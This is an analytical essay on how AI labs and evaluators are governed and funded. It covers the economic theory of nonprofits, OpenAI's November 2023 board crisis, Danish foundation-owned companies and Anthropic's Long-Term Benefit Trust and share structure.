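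Good tests alone do not show that an AI evaluator is independent. An evaluator could run every test correctly and still mislead the public if the developer chose which models to include or which results to release. In its work at OpenAI, Transluce controls its analysis but does not fully control what it may examine or publish.

The numbers themselves do not transfer to AI. The sponsors in the Cochrane review paid for the research or supplied the product, while METR and Transluce take no payment from the developers they currently assess. Free access and the hope of future access may influence an evaluator less than money does, or more if the evaluator cannot work without them. Medicine has thousands of studies on similar questions, some with company funding and some without, and nobody has a comparable set for AI.

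Sponsors of drug research nearly always want to hear that their product works and is safe. An AI developer wants to hear that its model is safe, but it may also welcome a frightening report about the model's capabilities, because capability attracts customers and investors. Donors who fear AI may find such a report more persuasive than a reassuring one. Evaluators may therefore also be biased towards alarm, so publishing bad news does not prove that they are independent.

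### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Several proposals would let companies pay for evaluations without choosing or rewarding individual evaluators. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading developers pool money in an assessment fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

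Suppose five developers each paid $20 million a year into a common fund, and a board with no members from the companies distributed the $100 million. If one evaluator published a damaging report on OpenAI, the company could not cut that evaluator's grant. It could stop contributing, but the fund would still have 80% of its income and could spread the loss across all the evaluators. An industry body should not run the fund, because all five developers might prefer evaluators who ask easier questions.

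A common fund would also reduce the need for donors with AI shares, but it would not give evaluators access to unreleased models, which is harder to replace than money. Even if an evaluator had guaranteed funding, the company could still withdraw its desk space, computing and access to models the week after an unwelcome report, unless a law or binding contract prevented this.

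## Whether charitable status earns trust and changes incentives

Charity law limits what the people who run a charity can take out of it. Economists have argued since the 1980s that this limit makes nonprofits more trustworthy than companies when donors and customers cannot check what they are paying for. If that is also true of AI, a charity's promise to hold back a dangerous model should deserve more trust than a company's.

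### The economic theory of nonprofits

Henry Hansmann, an American legal scholar, gave the best-known version of the argument in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He called the problem "contract failure". *Assessing the "Contract Failure" Explanation for Nonprofit Organizations and Their Tax-Exempt Status* illustrates it with famine relief. A donor who pays for food in another country rarely sees whether it arrives, so a company could deliver half of it and keep the rest of the money. A charity could also deliver only half, but its managers would have less reason to do so because they could not lawfully keep the rest. Nursing care raises the same problem because it is hard to observe how well someone else is being looked after.

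Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. Customers and the public cannot tell how safe a model is.
2. Owners who may take the profits gain by spending less on safety than they promised.
3. The nondistribution constraint stops a charity's leaders from taking the profits, which weakens that motive.
4. A charity's promises about safety are therefore more credible than a company's.

Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs*, turned the idea into a mathematical model. The founder in their model can be completely selfish, and nobody needs secret information. It is enough that customers pay first and cannot write quality into the contract, so the owner can exploit them after the sale. A nonprofit's founder can still enjoy a surplus indirectly, for example through a nicer office or shorter hours, but these perks are worth less than cash.

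In a simplified version, a founder tests AI models for customers who pay in advance. A thorough test costs $60,000 and is worth $100,000 to the customer, while a careless one costs $20,000 and is worth $50,000. The founder would give up $25,000 to avoid doing careless work. In a charity, each dollar of surplus is worth only 50 cents to the founder. The table shows the founder's choice once a customer has paid $100,000.

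| | Thorough test | Careless test |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Value to a company's owner | $40,000 | $80,000 − $25,000 = $55,000 |
| Value to a charity's founder | $20,000 | $40,000 − $25,000 = $15,000 |

The company's owner would do the careless test. Customers can predict this, so they would pay the company no more than $50,000, which would leave the owner $5,000 better off after costs and discomfort. The charity's founder would do the thorough test, so customers would pay the full $100,000 and the founder would get perks worth $20,000. Even a selfish founder therefore does better by giving up the right to profits. Glaeser and Shleifer also show that unrestricted donations would go to nonprofits rather than companies even without tax advantages.

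The constraint reduces the temptation to cheat but does not remove it. If a thorough test cost $80,000 instead of $60,000, a careless one would save $60,000, worth $30,000 to the charity's founder. That is more than the $25,000 of discomfort, so the charity would choose the careless test too. Releasing a frontier AI model a few months early can be worth billions of dollars, so the temptation may be too large for the constraint to overcome.

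### Objections from other economists and lawyers

*Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations*, in the Michigan Law Review, argues that contract failure explains why donors prefer nonprofits but not why customers would. Donors pay for something other people receive, whereas customers usually find out whether a product works. On this view, contract failure theory fits METR and Transluce, which rely largely on donations, better than it fits a laboratory selling a chatbot.

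Many of the people who need protection from a dangerous model are neither donors nor customers. If criminals use a chatbot to attack a hospital, the patients may never have used it. A customer who wants a more capable model might even prefer the developer to spend less on safety. Customers' trust in a charity therefore does little to protect these patients. They benefit from the charity's legal duty to serve the public, but somebody has to enforce that duty.

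A more recent article, *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), concludes that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy, and that it is a mistake to compare only what nonprofit and for-profit managers would gain by cheating. The objection makes sense because managers also consider what they could lose. Suppose there is a 10% chance that customers will discover a careless test. An owner who would lose a $1 million company faces an expected loss of $100,000 to save $40,000. A charity's director who would be $150,000 worse off without the job faces an expected loss of only $15,000 for perks worth $20,000, so, conscience aside, only the owner has good reason to be honest.

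Reputation can have a similar effect. Vlassopoulos (2009), in *Quality, Reputation and the Choice of Organizational Form*, extended Glaeser and Shleifer's model to repeat customers and found that founders prefer for-profit status when reputations can be sustained. An AI company that sells a bad coding assistant soon loses its customers to a company with a better one. But reputation does little to prevent a rare disaster, because a company can neglect safety for years without a visible failure, and its customers can punish it only after the disaster.

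The theory has more support in nursing homes, one of its standard examples. Comondore and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies that compared the quality of for-profit and nonprofit homes. In 40 of them, all the statistically significant differences favoured the nonprofits, and in three, they all favoured the for-profit homes. The other studies had less consistent results. These studies did not assign homes to owners at random, so the nonprofits may have had other advantages, such as richer patients. Nursing homes also differ from AI organisations that need billions of dollars in new capital every few months.

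### What OpenAI's founders promised

OpenAI's founders made a similar argument when they announced the nonprofit in December 2015. They wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They wrote that they could better focus on a positive human impact because their research was free from financial obligations.

That was true only while donations could pay for the work. The announcement mentioned $1 billion in commitments, but by OpenAI's later account the nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Elon Musk and somewhat more than $90 million from other donors. The shares sold when Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, went public in November were worth about $93.5 billion, almost 700 times the total of those donations. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) puts the company's commitments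 to buy computing at roughly $800 billion, a scale no charity has ever reached through donations.

A laboratory that turns to investors must offer them a prospect of a return, so its leaders have to care about profits whether or not they can keep any themselves. OpenAI tried to limit this pressure in 2019 by creating a capped-profit company. The caps reduced investors' claims on extraordinary profits, but the company still needed to earn ordinary profits because investors would not have funded the next model if they had expected to lose their money.

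Staff incentives also changed when employees began to receive equity. The nondistribution constraint still bound the nonprofit, but hundreds of people who did its work could now become rich if the company's value rose. An employee with $2 million in equity would lose $200,000 if a cautious decision reduced the company's value by 10%. Many would accept that loss for a good reason, but a charity that pays only salaries does not have to ask its staff to accept it.

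Competitors put pressure on a laboratory whoever owns it. If a charity delays its model for six months and three companies release similar ones, the public may be no safer and the charity may have less influence over what happens next. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, asked in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) whether competition, including from open Chinese models, would make Anthropic and OpenAI rethink some of their guardrails. A wholly charitable laboratory would face the same question, because although it could afford to stop, it would still have to believe that stopping helped.

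The constraint also doesn't limit the pursuit of prestige and influence. A scientist may want to be first to build AGI, and a chief executive may want to advise presidents. In the numerical example, a charity's founder values each dollar of surplus at 50 cents because perks are a poor substitute for cash. But if the founder wants to lead the field, each dollar of surplus spent on a bigger model could be worth a full dollar to them, and the charity would behave exactly like the company. When OpenAI's founders argued in 2017 about who would control a for-profit company, the dispute was about power as well as money.

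### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal control of the company, and investors had no votes on its board. Three directors had left earlier that year. The remaining six were Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three people who did not work for OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. Four votes were now enough to remove Altman, and Sutskever joined the three outsiders in voting to do so.

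#### Five days in November

On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned the same day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

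Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. The directors refused, and on Sunday night they replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. They wrote that Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions.

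On Tuesday night, four days after dismissing Altman, the board agreed to take him back. Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* that most of the directors who had removed him, Toner, McCauley and Sutskever, soon lost their seats. D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor as chair and the economist Larry Summers.

#### Why formal control was not enough

OpenAI's directors had the votes, but the staff could put pressure on them without proving that they had acted unlawfully, because Microsoft could offer the staff jobs. If nearly everyone had left, the charity would have controlled a company with plenty of computers and contracts but almost nobody to develop its models. Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so the departing staff could have continued much of their work there.

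Many employees also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy shares from staff at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. Employees had other reasons to sign the letter too. Some admired Altman or feared for the mission, and the directors had told them very little about why they removed him. The letter does not show which of these motives mattered most.

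In an essay on nonprofit governance, the economist Glaeser pointed out that a nonprofit's managers answer only to a board, which rarely answers to anyone outside the organisation. He predicted that nonprofits would often come to resemble workers' cooperatives, and found signs that elite workers had taken control of hospitals, museums, universities and churches. At OpenAI, researchers and engineers whom any competitor would have hired overruled the charity's board in less than a week.

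Glaeser thought that nonprofits captured in this way still do their basic work reasonably well, probably because they compete with others. This is less reassuring in AI because, while competition for patients can improve hospital care, competition between AI laboratories also pushes them to release models sooner.

#### Later accounts

Toner gave a fuller explanation in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She said the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them.

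Sutskever testified in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors. It accused Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against each other. Most of its screenshots came from Murati. Sutskever said he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not friendly with Altman. In hindsight, he thought the directors had rushed the process because they lacked experience.

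He also described talks during the crisis about a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI. By his account, executives warned that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and Toner answered that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That position was defensible for a director of a charity whose purpose was to benefit humanity, not to preserve a company, but it was very unlikely to persuade 770 people to stay.

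The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board removed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of concerns about product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI has not published the full report. Its summary treats trust and safety as separate issues, but they are hard to separate in Toner's complaint about inaccurate safety information.

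#### What the episode tests

In 2023, OpenAI's board failed to enforce its decision to dismiss the chief executive, the most basic power any board has. Critics of OpenAI's present structure reasonably conclude that the OpenAI Foundation's right to dismiss the company's directors may be of little use if most of the staff object. People with a financial stake in the company also have far more to lose now than in 2023.

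But the directors also made the test harder than necessary. They had no permanent successor ready, gave their largest partner almost no warning and never published evidence for their accusation. A board that had prepared for months might have kept enough of the staff. Altman was also unusually popular with employees, and few of them would threaten to resign because a committee delayed a model by a few weeks. The Safety and Security Committee asked to delay two models and met no pushback, which suggests that a charity can use modest powers successfully even if its largest power is nearly unusable.

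### Evidence on trust and conduct

Donors seem to favour well-governed charities. *The Effect of Nonprofit Governance on Donations* (Harris, Petrovits and Yetman, 2015) studied 10,846 American charities from 2008 to 2010. It grouped the governance answers on their tax returns into seven dimensions, such as written policies, independent audits and how the board set pay. On six of the seven, charities with higher scores tended to receive more in donations and government grants. Later work by the same researchers linked stronger governance with fewer losses of charitable assets.

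Donors may not have been responding to the governance itself. A charity with a capable chief executive may have both better policies and better fundraisers, and large grantmakers sometimes require the policies before they give. The study compares charities only with one another, so it cannot show that people trust a charity more than a company. On this evidence, a young AI evaluator that adopts a conflict policy and commissions an audit probably won't put donors off, and may attract them.

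Opinion polls suggest that nonprofits start with an advantage in public trust. In a 2024 survey for Independent Sector, an association of American nonprofits, 57% of respondents expressed high trust in nonprofits. In 2025 Gallup and Bentley University found that only 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. The surveys used different questions, so the 26-point gap is only a rough indication. Neither covered companies controlled by a charity, such as OpenAI, and the trust people have in a local food bank may not extend to them.

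#### Foundation-owned companies in Denmark

Denmark offers the best evidence on charities that control large businesses. Foundations there control some of the country's biggest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping group Maersk. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other Danish firms. Børsting and Thomsen (2017) found that these companies also had better reputations, paid their employees more and kept them longer.

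These results fit the theory that an owner with less interest in quick profits can be more patient. They do not prove it, because founders usually give a company to a foundation after it has succeeded. Patience is also only part of what the public needs from an AI company, which may have to decide whether a new product is too dangerous to sell. A brewery can be stable, generous and well regarded without facing that decision.

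*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021), by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen, examined about a hundred Danish companies. It measured "managerial distance", or how separate the foundation's leadership was from the company's, for example because different people sat on the two boards. Companies with more distance tended to perform better financially, probably because foundation directors who do not run the business can judge it more objectively. This finding raises a concern about the OpenAI Foundation, nine of whose eleven directors also sit on the company's board, although the Danish study measured profits and not safety.

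Novo Nordisk shows that a foundation can control a company in practice. Its foundation has about 28% of the capital, close to the OpenAI Foundation's original stake, but about 77% of the votes. In October 2025 the company's chair and six other independent directors announced they would leave after disagreeing with the foundation about how fast to change the board. The foundation's chair took over as company chair, and the staff did not revolt. But the foundation acted because the company was losing ground to a competitor, so its interests matched those of the other shareholders. At OpenAI, a decision to put safety first may cost the other shareholders money.

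### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic tries to protect its mission without a charity in control. It is a PBC, like OpenAI Group, and its stated purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses most of its directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published in 2023, describes the trust as having five members with no financial interest in the company.

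#### Who appoints the directors

Anthropic's trust could at first choose one of five directors, rising to three over time, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). It now fills four of the board's seven seats through a single Class T share, which carries no right to profits and never expires.

The trustees choose their own successors in consultation with Anthropic. In October 2026 there were four trustees and one vacancy (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others are Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a good governance body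 but not an AI safety body, which is a fair description of their expertise.

Anthropic's seven founders have another special share. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its stock market listing, this share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of the public shareholders. Lichtenberg explains that the share disappears once the group holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

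Employees can also have a say over one designated director of the four the trust appoints. When the trust appoints that director, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the decision to a staff vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026). Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the company can put her there because the trust's power exempts it from a Nasdaq rule that would otherwise require an independent committee.

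To get a board that would dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, the trustees would need four votes out of seven. But if the staff sided with him, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman in November 2023, the trustees could be sure of replacing only three directors. Mowshowitz makes the stronger claim that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Giving staff a vote at least makes their power explicit, so a board would know before a crisis which of its decisions they could reverse.

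The trust also lacked a board majority just before the listing. One of its four seats was empty in October, which left three directors it had chosen and three others. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force. The trustees could restore their majority by filling the seat.

#### Who can change the terms

The public cannot see the agreement that governs Anthropic's trust, which is a weakness in an institution meant to reassure outsiders. Theo Francis of the Wall Street Journal calls the trust opaque and reports that it can block important company decisions under undisclosed terms (*Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, translated in Bilanz, 2026).

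The pre-listing charter did not let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's special share into an ordinary one required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes of shareholder. But loops suspects that the unpublished agreement contains a way to dissolve the trust. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it said a sufficiently large majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The founders now control half the ordinary votes, so it matters more whether this is still possible and how large the majority must be.

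OpenAI's equivalent terms are easier to check because the MOU is public, although the contract that defines its safety committee's powers is not.

#### Who can sue

Anthropic is not a charity, so no attorney general supervises its purpose as those of Delaware and California supervise the OpenAI Foundation's. Now that the company is listed, shareholders with at least $2 million of its stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offering price of $83, can sue the directors over how they balance its interests. Under Anthropic's 2023 design, the company and groups of long-standing shareholders with a large enough stake could also enforce the terms of the trust. The public cannot sue under either arrangement.

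| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The Foundation appoints all of them | The trust fills four seats; the founders' share normally decides the other three |
| Financial interest of the body in control | About a quarter of the company | None |
| Overlap with the company's board | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors | No trustee was a director in October 2026 |
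| Directors' duty on safety | Consider only the mission | Balance the mission, shareholders' returns and the interests of people affected |
| Who can change the terms | The company needs the Foundation's approval, and the state gets notice of major changes | Partly unknown, because the trust agreement is secret |
| Who can sue over the purpose | Attorneys general and a charity's own directors, as well as the company's larger shareholders | The company's larger shareholders |

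#### Which arrangement deserves more trust

Anthropic's trustees are better placed to be objective. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the trust loses nothing if a delayed release reduces the share price, and its members do not sit on the company's board. A similar separation was associated with better results in Denmark.

Anthropic's trustees have less power than OpenAI's safety committee, which can stop a particular model. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, notes that, according to the filing, the trust has no authority over strategy or daily management, so the trustees act mainly by choosing directors and giving advice. Anthropic's board has its own safety and risk committee, but that committee answers to the board, which may weigh safety against profit.

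Public benefit corporation (PBC) status mostly gives Anthropic's directors permission to put the public first. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors could not have refused Elon Musk's very high offer merely because they distrusted him. A PBC's directors might have been able to refuse it. But they would also be free to accept such an offer, and Sarah Kreps expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

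Anthropic has also put about 846.8 million shares, roughly 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that may give money to nonprofits. At the offering price the shares are worth about $70 billion, so Anthropic could become one of the largest sources of philanthropic money in the field. An evaluator that accepted a grant from the fund while testing Claude would be funded by shares whose value depends on Claude's success, and neither the trust nor PBC law would prevent this.
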